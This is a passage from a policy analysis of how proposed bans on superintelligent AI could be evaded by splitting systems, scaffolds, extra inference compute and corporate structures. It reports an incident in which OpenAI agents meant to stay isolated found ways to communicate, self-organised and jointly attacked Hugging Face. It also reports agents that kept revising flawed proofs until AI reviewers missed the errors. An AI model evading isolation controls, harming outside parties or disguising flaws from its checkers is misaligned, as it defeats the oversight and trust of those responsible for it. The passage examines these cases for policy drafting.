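Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures come from the records of the agents' work and measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong final results. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53 per cent that single agents failed. The difference between the kinds of team still suggests that somebody has to check the parts before combining them. A company that wants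 its split system to work well therefore has a reason to add an orchestrator, and the orchestrator makes it easier for a court to see the parts as one system.

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents lose when each has only part of the information. They designed 32 puzzles that a single agent could usually solve when it saw the whole puzzle, then gave two copies of the same model half the information each and let them talk. The "tax" is the single agent's average score minus the pair's. They ran every puzzle 50 times in each arrangement, with eleven models from seven providers. The weakest models lost about half of their success, and the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, though it didn't disappear. The loss was largest on spatial puzzles, such as finding a path through a maze.

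The pairs failed mostly because they communicated badly. Agents stated facts that neither had seen, didn't ask for information they lacked, didn't combine what they knew and accepted each other's answers without checking. Instructions that targeted these four habits recovered a substantial part of the loss. This weakens the case for relying on coordination losses to enforce a ban, because developers can easily reduce them and better models reduce them anyway.

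Very large teams may still be inefficient. Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents and found that one of Google's weaker models did best with seven. The number of turns the agents took grew roughly with the 1.7th power of the team's size, so doubling the team more than tripled it. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of teams that build web applications, found that token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents and rose in larger teams. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect limits like these. A model can read only so much text at once, so an orchestrator can take reports from only so many agents. These limits apply to teams whose agents have to communicate with each other, but not to a thousand specialists that work separately behind a router.

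Most of these comparisons hold the budget fixed, which suits an engineer who wants to spend money well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts when both had the same number of tokens for thinking. They explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. When one agent summarises a document for another, the summary can't contain more information about the answer than the document did, and it may contain less. Their argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of all the information it is given. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses long texts poorly, or when the team uses more computation.

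No published ban requires developers to give split and integrated systems the same budget. If a team of agents needs four times as many tokens to match a single agent, a rich company can pay for them. So although the studies with equal budgets are good evidence that splitting is expensive, they are much weaker evidence that a split system can't reach the level of capability that a law forbids.

### Long chains of steps

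A long task can fail because of one bad step. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and the steps fail independently, ten steps all succeed with probability 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Fifty steps all succeed less than 8 per cent of the time. A developer who wants ten steps to succeed 90 per cent of the time needs each step to work about 99 per cent of the time.

This calculation applies equally to a single agent that performs all ten steps, though people sometimes use it to argue against split systems. Having a different system perform each step adds nine handoffs. If each handoff succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.95^10 × 0.98^9, or about 50 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for the single agent.

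Splitting can also help because it lets the developer check the work at each step. Suppose three systems attempt each step and the majority answer wins, which triples the number of runs. If their errors are independent and the wrong answers always agree, each step now succeeds 99.3 per cent of the time and all ten succeed about 93 per cent of the time, not counting errors in handoffs.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) reports that researchers used decomposition to complete a million-step task without an error, which no single agent came close to doing. To have even a 50 per cent chance of this, a system must make no more than about one error in 1.4 million steps. The result shows that a long chain can succeed, but the researchers were able to divide that task into single steps in advance. Nobody can list a million small steps for starting a company or overthrowing a government.

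The assumption of independent errors matters just as much, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote among them doesn't correct a mistake they all make. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* models this as a floor below which repeated attempts can't reduce the error rate. A single agent also has a floor, because extra thinking eventually stops helping. With enough attempts, the group makes fewer errors than the single agent if its floor is lower. Systems trained on different data might share fewer mistakes, so a company that splits its product into real specialists could gain some reliability as well as legal cover.

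### Whether a split system can keep up

One could argue that drafters needn't worry about split systems because integrated ones will always be better. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports a related worry from Bostrom and the essayist Gwern that competition would give developers a strong incentive to make specialised tools more general, even if the specialised versions were safer. If they were right, companies would abandon split systems for commercial reasons, and a ban on integrated ones would be enough.

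This argument is fairly convincing without a ban, but a ban removes the integrated competitor. A company that obeys the letter of the law must then choose between a split system and no system, and it will build the split one if customers will pay for it. The law also sets its threshold at a human level, not at the level of the best possible AI. Suppose an integrated system would do a job 40 per cent better than the best human experts, and splitting it reduces its performance by a fifth. The split version would still be 12 per cent better than the experts.

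In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) deny that integrated systems must be better. They argue that real-world tasks vary so much that a single model has to compromise among them, whereas an orchestrator can send each part of a task to an agent that suits it. Their argument is largely theoretical and concerns efficiency, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it holds for some tasks and fails badly for others. But even a split system that is somewhat worse than an integrated one can be just as much of a problem for a drafter.

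The better argument against worrying is that companies may be unable to build the parts. The example works only if a company can train a system to outperform every human lawyer without making it outperform humans at most other things. Chess shows that this is possible for a closed game with fixed rules, but a good lawyer has to understand business, medicine, engineering and how people behave. If superhuman legal work requires broad general ability, a system that can do it will exceed the threshold by itself and the split will fail, unless developers can remove the unwanted abilities afterwards.

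The experiments on teams don't settle this, because they used general models rather than trained specialists. On the web benchmark, Kim and colleagues tested thirteen teams that mixed strong and weak general models. Compared with teams made only of the stronger model, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average, and decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. These results provide little evidence about how well a superhuman chemist and a superhuman lawyer would work together.

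A company will also find it hard to build a split system that both keeps up with integrated systems and is easy to defend in court. It can reduce the performance lost by splitting the system if it connects the parts more closely, with a shared memory, a constant exchange of data and an orchestrator that checks everything. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents might eventually exchange their internal numerical states directly, without having to put everything into words. But each of these improvements gives a prosecutor better evidence that the parts form one system. If the parts could no longer produce an answer separately, they would count as one model under the inference test described earlier. This tradeoff helps the regulator most with tasks that need the parts to work together, and hardly at all with a router.

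### Groups that nobody designed

A group of agents can also form without the company planning it, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026 in the incident that Sanders's office cites. OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined a single attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

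The agents also organised themselves. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone.

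The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. The exact numbers may therefore be somewhat off, but the messages leave little doubt that the agents they were studying coordinated. The incident shows that hundreds of agents, far more than the nine in each of Kim and colleagues' experimental teams, can divide up work for several days. But METR didn't compare the group with a single agent given the same computing power, so the incident doesn't show that groups of this size are efficient.

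The group was not AGI by the test that Tomašev and colleagues propose, because it did things its members couldn't do alone in only one narrow area and for less than a week. A drafter should be more concerned about how to count the systems involved. OpenAI's design had tens of thousands of separate agents, but there was one system of about 1,200 agents if communicating makes them a system, or one of about 700 if they must act together. The membership also changed from hour to hour. Testing each model before release couldn't have measured the group, because the group didn't exist yet.

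A definition based on the developer's design would leave this group out, because the developer designed the agents to stay apart. A definition based on any exchange of messages would include it, but would also count two companies' booking agents as one system if they had once arranged a meeting. A drafter needs a definition between these two, such as one that requires both continuing exchange and a shared task, and has to decide how long the exchange must continue.

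The UK draft punishes a developer only if it acted with intent or recklessness. Before July 2026, a company whose isolated agents had combined into something dangerous could plausibly have said that nobody expected it. Now that METR has published its findings, a company that runs thousands of agents side by side would find that much harder to claim.

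## When a permitted model crosses the threshold only in use

A developer can stay under a threshold without splitting the system. A single model can score below the limit before release and exceed it later, with the same weights, because somebody runs it differently. The model may work longer on each problem, or its scaffold may give it more attempts, better tools or a better record of its earlier work.

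### How fixed weights gain capability

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it runs the same calculation on all the text so far, including its own output. Longer reasoning helps because the model can write down an intermediate result and then use it as input, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. If somebody deletes the text, the next request starts again from the same weights.

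A scaffold can also make the model attempt a task repeatedly, as in the earlier example of fifty tries. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 22 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90 per cent.

However, the 22 attempts produce 22 answers, of which about two are right, and somebody has to pick one. Picking at random brings the success rate back to 10 per cent, while a checker that recognises right answers without error gives the full 90 per cent. If the checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten, each attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability 0.10 and an accepted wrong answer with probability 0.09. Taking the first accepted answer then gives a success rate of about 52 per cent, allowing for the small chance that the checker accepts nothing, so even this fairly good checker loses nearly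 half of the gain.

The 10 per cent must also be the chance of solving each problem. A model that always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest also averages 10 per cent, but a thousand attempts at each problem won't raise its score.

Tools let a model hand over work that it does badly. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a team of agents built largely on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a question about geometric tilings, the agents rewrote its core as a list of logical conditions and gave the list to a standard program that searches for values satisfying all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro by itself attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was far harder for this problem.

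A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the scaffold has to select what to keep in memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a scaffold that did this badly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. After every move, the scaffold deleted the private reasoning of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and once the history passed 175,000 characters it deleted the oldest messages too. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every move.

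OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on *compaction*, which replaces the older part of a long history with a summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the organisation that runs the benchmark later found a larger gap with a newer model.

### One model on both sides of a limit

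ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's flagship model under two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The scores measure how efficiently the model solves the games compared with people. The costs are for the whole test, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

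| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

Suppose a law banned any model that scores at least 90 per cent on this test. Astra would be legal in every row of the Standard column and illegal in every row of the other, with the same weights throughout. The law would have to specify a harness before anyone could say whether OpenAI had complied. (A real ban would need a much broader test, since these are puzzle games with fixed rules, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.)

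The scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from different effort settings, so comparing them doesn't fully isolate the effect of the harness. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Longer reasoning generally helped under the Standard harness, although low effort did worse than none. It made almost no difference under the other harness, so the better record of earlier work explains most of the gap.

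The better harness also cost less to run at every setting, and it used 49 per cent fewer tokens on games that both harnesses solved. Here, a limit on inference compute would have caught the weaker configuration first. A drafter might write such a limit if they expect a model to become dangerous only when somebody spends a lot on running it.

Spending did seem to matter in mathematics, though less. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so the checking is about as reliable as it can be. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of Astra solved two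 problems, and the four other models solved none.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups, which brought the total to five solved problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The solutions to the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so a $300 limit would have prevented all three. But because the setups changed along with the budgets, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the larger budgets alone.

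They also show how misleading the calculation about 22 attempts can be. Astra solved five problems, one of them in all six attempts and another in all four, but its 172 attempts at the other problems all failed. The extra spending raised the share of problems solved on this test from 3 to 7 per cent, which would matter only to a law with a very low limit. The failures don't prove that AI can't solve the remaining problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them through a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Those solutions may not have come from Astra, so they don't show what it could have done with more money.

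The mathematics team gained more. Epoch AI tested it on 48 research-level problems without letting its developers see them. The team solved 23, or 48 per cent, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 19 per cent. This comparison is less controlled than ARC Prize's because the team, unlike the single model, had no limit on tokens. It could also call Gemini Deep Think, a separate reasoning system, so some of the gain may come from that system.

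*AI co-mathematician* also reports that when an agent couldn't repair a flawed argument, it sometimes kept revising until the AI agents reviewing it could no longer find the flaw. This was relatively rare, but it means extra attempts can make errors more convincing as well as produce more right answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, expects inference compute to help most with tasks whose solutions people can verify objectively, such as some mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time.

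These uneven gains may still be enough to cross the threshold of a ban that counts domains. Suppose the threshold is eleven of twenty domains, and a model with an ordinary scaffold outperforms humans in eight. A better scaffold adds four domains in which computers can check the answers. The model now outperforms humans in twelve domains and is over the threshold, although it hasn't improved at all in the remaining eight.

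### Why rules about training compute miss the change

Researchers described this gap before drafters proposed banning superintelligence. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, including tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several answers, and better data for small amounts of further training.

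To compare the techniques, they calculated each one's *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more training compute a model would need to perform as well without the technique as it does with it. The gain was above 5 for most of the techniques and above 20 for some. For example, adding a checker that picked the best of 100 candidate answers improved performance on a mathematics test by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, but it took about 200 times the usual compute for inference.

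Any further training typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. A developer with a 10^24 FLOP model would therefore add at most about 10^22 FLOP to its legal total, while the model might perform like one trained with five or twenty times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's experiments and had little confidence in individual estimates. The gains were also often confined to one kind of task, so a model that performs arithmetic as if trained with twenty times the compute won't necessarily do so on other tasks.

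Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in initial training compute. If somebody runs a 10^24 FLOP model with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, its effective exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It should then perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold of 10^25, although its compute still counts as 10^24 FLOP under the law. Ord warns against relying too much on the formula, because the benefit of extra inference compute depends on the task, and users can adjust the amount for each one. He also notes that many current methods reach a plateau beyond which more inference compute doesn't help. Raising the plateau takes more research, and in early 2025 he thought developers were raising it quickly.

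Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that three legal texts did not appear to count inference compute toward their thresholds: the EU AI Act, a 2023 US executive order (since revoked), and California's vetoed bill SB 1047. The California bill would have regulated a copy of a model "combined with other software", but only if the original model was already regulated. A scaffold around a smaller model would therefore have remained outside the bill.

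They recommend converting extra inference compute into equivalent training compute. A model trained in the usual proportions normally uses somewhat less inference compute per request than the square root of its training compute, or about 10^11 FLOP for a 10^24 FLOP model. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, after which most capabilities level off. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the normal amount can reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

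In their example, a developer runs the 10^24 FLOP model with 10^15 FLOP per request. They call this a thousandfold increase, but it is ten thousandfold. The mistake doesn't change their conclusion, because they treat the extra inference as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute, and gains in general capabilities level off at that point. Multiplying 10^24 by 100 gives 10^26 FLOP, which puts the model above the EU threshold.

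Ord objects that such a threshold would regulate uses of a model, whereas existing thresholds identify potentially dangerous models. The same model could be above the threshold for one request and below it for the next. This is a serious objection to a licensing rule for developers, but less so to a ban like the UK draft, which already makes operating a superintelligent system a separate offence. Pistillo and Villalobos admit that regulators would also struggle to monitor inference on the hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP.

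A bigger problem is that the conversion counts only gains that come from using more compute. The harness that used less compute would have lowered Astra's converted total while raising its score. Compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine first, and *Beyond Training* describes an emerging view in the literature that training thresholds work as an initial screen but can't be the whole regime.

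MIRI's treaty draft has the same gap in its definitions. It defines a "training run" as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", including further training and repeated self-play. Suppose a developer runs a model with a compute-intensive search procedure, then trains the model to imitate the results. Only the second step is a training run, because the search leaves the weights unchanged.

Like prompting, most scaffolds would fall outside the draft's definition of frontier methods. The definition covers a newly published training algorithm but not a published scaffold that doubles a model's score. The drafters had good reason to limit the definition, since a rule that covered all prompting would cover every chatbot user.

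A scaffolded model could still meet the draft's definition of superintelligence, but a government would have to prove this directly. The draft's presumption about unauthorised development wouldn't normally apply to someone who only adds a scaffold to a permitted model.

### Judging a model by what it can be made to do

The obvious remedy is to define the ban by *elicited capability*, what a model can do with the best scaffold and inference compute that somebody could reasonably give it. Sanders and Casar's first summary came close, covering a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. Under the hypothetical 90 per cent limit, Astra would be illegal even if OpenAI supplied it only with the Standard harness, because anyone with access to the right settings could easily switch harnesses.

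The word "modified" covers less than it seems to. Replacing a system's harness modifies the system but leaves the model's weights the same, so if the law regulates models, the developer can say that nobody has modified anything. Running an unchanged system a thousand times, or for longer, may not count as modifying either the system or the model. A drafter could avoid the argument by covering any capability that a system "can readily be made to exhibit by changing its settings, software, tools or inference compute". The list should also include further training, since a little of it is often the cheapest way to teach a model to use a tool.

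The bill's later wording, as reported, is less helpful. The sponsors' release in the Orlando Advocate describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance or "has" the capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity. A model can have a capability that nobody has used yet. But "exceeds" more naturally describes observed results, and a company would ask which harness the model must be using when it exceeds human performance.

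An elicitation rule also needs a limit on what the scaffold may contribute. Any model that can call a chess program plays superhuman chess, but the law should not count this as the model's own ability, because nearly every model that can use a computer would then gain a domain for each piece of superhuman software on the market. To check where an ability comes from, a tester could replace the model with a much weaker one and leave the scaffold unchanged. If the team still performs at a superhuman level, the ability belongs mostly to the scaffold. The mathematics team raises the same problem because one of its tools is itself an AI system. An aggregation clause should specify whether to add that system's abilities to the model's.

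### Who supplies the scaffold

The developer usually knows best how to run its own model, as OpenAI's result with two settings shows. Under a ban, it would also have the strongest reason to withhold that knowledge. OpenAI complained about a low score in July 2026, but it would welcome one if a high score made its product illegal. An official who tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the benchmark's generic harness, without OpenAI's advice, would have recorded about a third of what the model could do.

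An independent tester has the opposite weakness. ARC Prize treats its Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies because every model gets the same minimal interface. That is sensible for a ranking, but whoever enforces a ban needs to know how capable the model can become, and equal treatment can hide this. The tester may not have to build better tools to find out. In another setup, Astra could write and run code, and it built its own navigation, combat and planning programs for the games. A scaffold may therefore need to supply little more than a place to run programs.

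A drafter can deal with both weaknesses by requiring the developer to hand over the settings it uses in its own products and research, and by counting the highest credible score that anybody obtains. The highest score matters because one successful run can prove that a capability exists, even if a hundred other testers failed to find it. But with enough testers, somebody will eventually get a high score by luck, so the law should require the tester to repeat it before accepting a claim such as that a system outperforms doctors. One success is enough for a mathematical proof, so Astra's solutions to two of the Erdős problems would count even though it solved them in only one of three attempts.

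### What gun law says about "readily"

American courts already apply a similar test to firearms. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers a weapon that "may readily be converted to expel a projectile by the action of an explosive". Companies began selling kits that customers could assemble at home, and some claimed that a kit wasn't a firearm and that they therefore needed no licence, serial numbers or background checks. Police sent the federal government about 1,600 of these untraceable guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

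The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) responded in 2022 with a rule that the Act covers some of these kits. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule, 7–2, against a claim that the Act could never cover a kit. The Court pointed to the "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained all the parts of a pistol and took about 20 minutes to assemble with common tools. It said other kits might be too incomplete or too hard to assemble to count, and left those for later cases.

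ATF's rule lists factors for deciding what "readily" means, including the time, ease, expertise and equipment required and the availability of other parts. These factors apply quite well to AI. Switching on two settings takes minutes and no special skill, so a model that needs only that is about as ready as the pistol kit. A model that needs something like the mathematics team is not as ready, at least until somebody publishes or sells the software. For AI, the list should also include the cost of computing power.

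Courts are unlikely to strike down the law for using the word "readily". ATF observes that courts have repeatedly upheld the word in the federal definition of a machine gun against claims that it was too vague. In *VanDerStok*, the U.S. Supreme Court also refused to apply the rule that doubts about a criminal statute favour the defendant, because the text and context made it clear that the Act covers some kits. It relied partly on the statute's express inclusion of starter guns, which need some work before they can fire a bullet. The pistol kit needed no more work than that. A drafter of an AI ban could also put an example in the statute, stating that a system is readily convertible if it needs only settings, tools or scaffolds that its developer already uses.

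The comparison with pistol kits has limits. People know what a finished pistol does, and an expert can time how long it takes to finish one, but nobody knows the best possible scaffold for a new model. A developer may therefore not know that its product is one small program away from the threshold. The Court also required that a kit already be a "weapon", and reasoned that such nouns can describe unfinished objects when their intended function is clear. A general-purpose model has no clear intended function of this kind, and its developer will call it a finished product. The ban should therefore cover conversion expressly, rather than rely on a court to read it into the word "system".

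### Setting the budget

A model's score depends on how much output and how many attempts it is allowed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that the organisation gives models a million output tokens per attempt and four attempts per problem on another set of unsolved problems. Epoch AI also hoped to try techniques from recent AI discoveries later. An official applying a ban would have to make similar choices, and a company facing prison sentences would dispute all of them.

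The law could let the tester spend as much as a human expert would cost. This rule is easy to explain, but Ord points out that the first systems to match people may cost more to run than human labour. A system that outperformed every lawyer at twice a lawyer's fee would be legal, then become illegal once computing prices fell far enough, even though the system hadn't changed. Ord sees an advantage in a period when human-level systems are this expensive, because researchers could study them before they become widespread. But a legislature that wants to prevent superintelligence from existing at all can't accept a budget that permits it while it is expensive to run.

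The budget should instead depend on the harm. The UK draft's definition concerns serious damage to national security, so the budget should be what a hostile government or a large criminal group could spend on one operation. That is perhaps millions of pounds, which makes a limit of $300 far too low. For a definition that counts domains, testers could measure each system at several budgets, and the law could specify the largest budget at which results count. Publishing all the results would also show whether performance was still rising at the largest budget tested, which a single score can't show.

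### Scaffolds invented after release

A model may be far below the threshold with every scaffold that exists when its developer releases it, then exceed the threshold two years later with a new one. It would be unfair to convict the developer of building a superintelligence because of a scaffold that nobody had thought of at release. The criminal offence of developing a superintelligence should therefore depend on what the developer knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. The person who adds the new scaffold may commit a separate offence.

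Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", under which protective measures begin below the level of capability that people consider dangerous. The size of the buffer depends heavily on the quality of the test. At high effort, Astra scored 45 points more under the better harness. To enforce a limit of 90 per cent, a regulator who tested only with the Standard harness and wanted to allow for a gain of that size would have to ban everything above 45 per cent, including a great many harmless models. A regulator who used the better harness would need a buffer only for improvements that nobody had found yet.

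The law can also require new tests after release. According to the press release in the Orlando Advocate, the proposed US department would monitor advanced systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" for dangerous capabilities. If a retest shows that a permitted model now exceeds the threshold, a developer that runs it on its own servers can stop offering it or block the scaffold. The law can make it an offence to do neither after a warning.

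A developer can't withdraw weights it has published. Ord argues that inference scaling makes open weights less dangerous, because every user has to pay the high running costs. That protection depends on dangerous use being expensive, and Astra's best results came from the cheaper harness. A drafter who uses a safety buffer should therefore make it larger for models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

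## When the work is divided among several companies

The company with five systems could move each one into a separate company and have a sixth company run the router. Each of the first five could then truthfully say that its system outperforms humans in only four domains, and the sixth could say that its router outperforms them in none. Whether the law can treat the six as one developer depends on what connects them. They may have a common owner or be independent firms that work together under contracts. They may also have no agreement at all, as when one firm publishes a model and another builds a scaffold for it without asking.

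Rules about corporate control work well against a common owner. They reach some contracts, but they don't reach strangers at all.

### Companies with the same owner

A company's *affiliates* are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controller. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes the largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, places its heaviest duties on developers whose revenue, combined with their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses much the same formula. A developer with revenue of $900 million therefore can't avoid these duties by splitting into three affiliated companies with $300 million each.

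But an affiliate rule combines only the quantity that the statute applies it to. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but not their computing power. To be a "frontier developer", a person must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and its sister company trains it further with 4 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, yet on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used more than 10^26 itself. A ban's affiliate rule should apply both to whatever the ban measures and to the acts it prohibits.

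The drafter also has to define control. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), offers three alternative tests. One company controls another if it holds at least 25 per cent of the votes, can appoint a majority of the board, or otherwise exercises "a controlling influence". The first test is easy to apply but can cover too much. If an investment fund holds 25 per cent of the votes in each of four competing AI companies, all four become affiliates, even if they share no staff, models or plans. A fund with 24 per cent does not meet this test, though it may have more influence in practice if it also supplies the companies' computing power. The third test can cover that fund, but leaves room for dispute about what influence is "controlling".

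Ball applies the affiliate rule to two thresholds. A developer must publish a document describing its models' intended behaviour if it has 25 million monthly users in the United States and minors may foreseeably use its products. A developer must publish a safety framework if it has spent $1 billion on frontier AI research over the previous 36 months. The user count includes users of affiliates' products and of "substantially similar offerings", so a company can't stay under 25 million by selling the same chatbot under three names.

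A drafter shouldn't copy the words "substantially similar" into a ban. They work for counting users, because a company that wants to hide how many customers it has will sell them several versions of the same product. But to hide the breadth of its capabilities, a company will split them among different systems, such as one for legal work and one for chemistry. Those systems are useful together because they are different, and a rule that adds up only similar products would count them separately.

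Even a good affiliate rule only establishes which companies are linked, so the law needs a separate clause setting out when their products count as one system. A conglomerate may own a tax program and a drug-design program that have never exchanged data, and common ownership is a poor reason to call them one superintelligence.

### Penalties for a group of companies

A parent company can put the riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Under ordinary company law, the parent normally loses only what it invested if the subsidiary can't pay a fine. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have told courts to disregard corporate formalities and make affiliated companies jointly liable if they had both designed their structure purposely and unreasonably to limit or avoid liability and thereby frustrated the recovery of penalties or damages.

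That provision helps a government collect money after it has proved a violation, but it doesn't help prove that the subsidiaries together built something none of them built alone. The word "purposely" also lets a group escape by showing that it set up its subsidiaries for tax reasons, years before it worked on AI.

The UK draft has no affiliate rule, which makes its fines easy to reduce. Under clause 17 of ControlAI's text, a company convicted of developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of "the person's total worldwide turnover", whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum is £2 billion. If it does the work through a subsidiary with a turnover of £5 million, the subsidiary's maximum fine is £18 million, less than a thousandth of the group's turnover. The court must also order forfeiture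 of the weights, code and hardware used in the offence, so the group would lose more than the fine. The drafters could close most of the gap by calculating the fine on the whole group's turnover.

The draft's monitoring rules have a similar weakness. Clause 12 requires designated suppliers of computing power to report every customer whose share of their capacity exceeds a prescribed proportion. Suppose the proportion is 5 per cent and a developer needs 20 per cent of a supplier's capacity. Five subsidiaries can rent 4 per cent each, and the supplier doesn't have to name any of them in its regular return. The supplier must keep a register of all its customers, which the government can ask to see, but the clause doesn't require the register to show who owns each customer.

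In the United States, Sanders and Casar propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies that violate or circumvent the ban. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the company would be dissolved, its charter cancelled and its business permanently ended. This is a severe threat to a company that does everything itself, but a group that loses one subsidiary can register another within days, unless the law also reaches the parent. Tom's Guide reports that violators would also forfeit intellectual property and other assets associated with the violation, which may deter a group more than dissolution would.

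### Regulating the company instead of the model

If developers can divide models and systems so easily, a legislature could regulate the company instead. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Under their proposal, the law would single out large developers by a feature of the business, such as how much it spends on AI research and development, and then regulate the company's conduct as a whole. Many of the risks depend on how a company protects its weights, uses its models internally and manages its research, and a rule that covers only a finished model can miss all of these. Training compute has also become a worse guide to what a model can do.

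Ball's draft bases its threshold on total spending on frontier research, which makes some kinds of splitting pointless. A company that has spent $1.2 billion is over the threshold whether it trained one model or forty, and so is a group of four affiliates that spent $300 million each. The draft also counts "contracted services" as research spending, so a company that spends $400 million itself and pays three independent firms $250 million each to train specialised models has spent $1.15 billion. If the firms instead raise their own money and take a share of later revenue, those payments may never appear as research spending, and the company may stay under the threshold.

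Four unrelated companies that spend $300 million each also fall below the spending threshold in Ball's draft, whatever their products can do together. The draft deliberately exempts small companies because it is a transparency law and aims to spare them paperwork. A ban can't exempt them so easily, because a small company that starts with somebody else's published model may need very little money to take it past a capability threshold. If researchers leave a large developer to found their own company, the new company isn't the developer's affiliate merely because they learned the work there.

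New companies have another advantage, because spending thresholds depend on past spending. Under Ball's draft, a developer's safety framework is due 120 days after its audited accounts first show that it has crossed the threshold. If a new company passes $1 billion in February 2027 and its auditors sign that year's accounts in March 2028, the framework is due in July 2028, about 17 months after the company crossed the threshold. This delay is tolerable for publishing a document, but a company could develop and release several generations of models in that time.

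Company-level rules are better used to support the ban. Stan reports that, once the US bill's pause ends, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. As a condition of the charter, the department could require the company to disclose its owners, affiliates and main development contracts, so officials would know which companies to examine together. But the bill's summary sets the threshold for advanced AI at 10^25 operations of training compute. Companies that each keep their systems below that threshold might not need a charter, so the department would learn least about the groups that had divided their work most thoroughly.

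### Firms joined by contract

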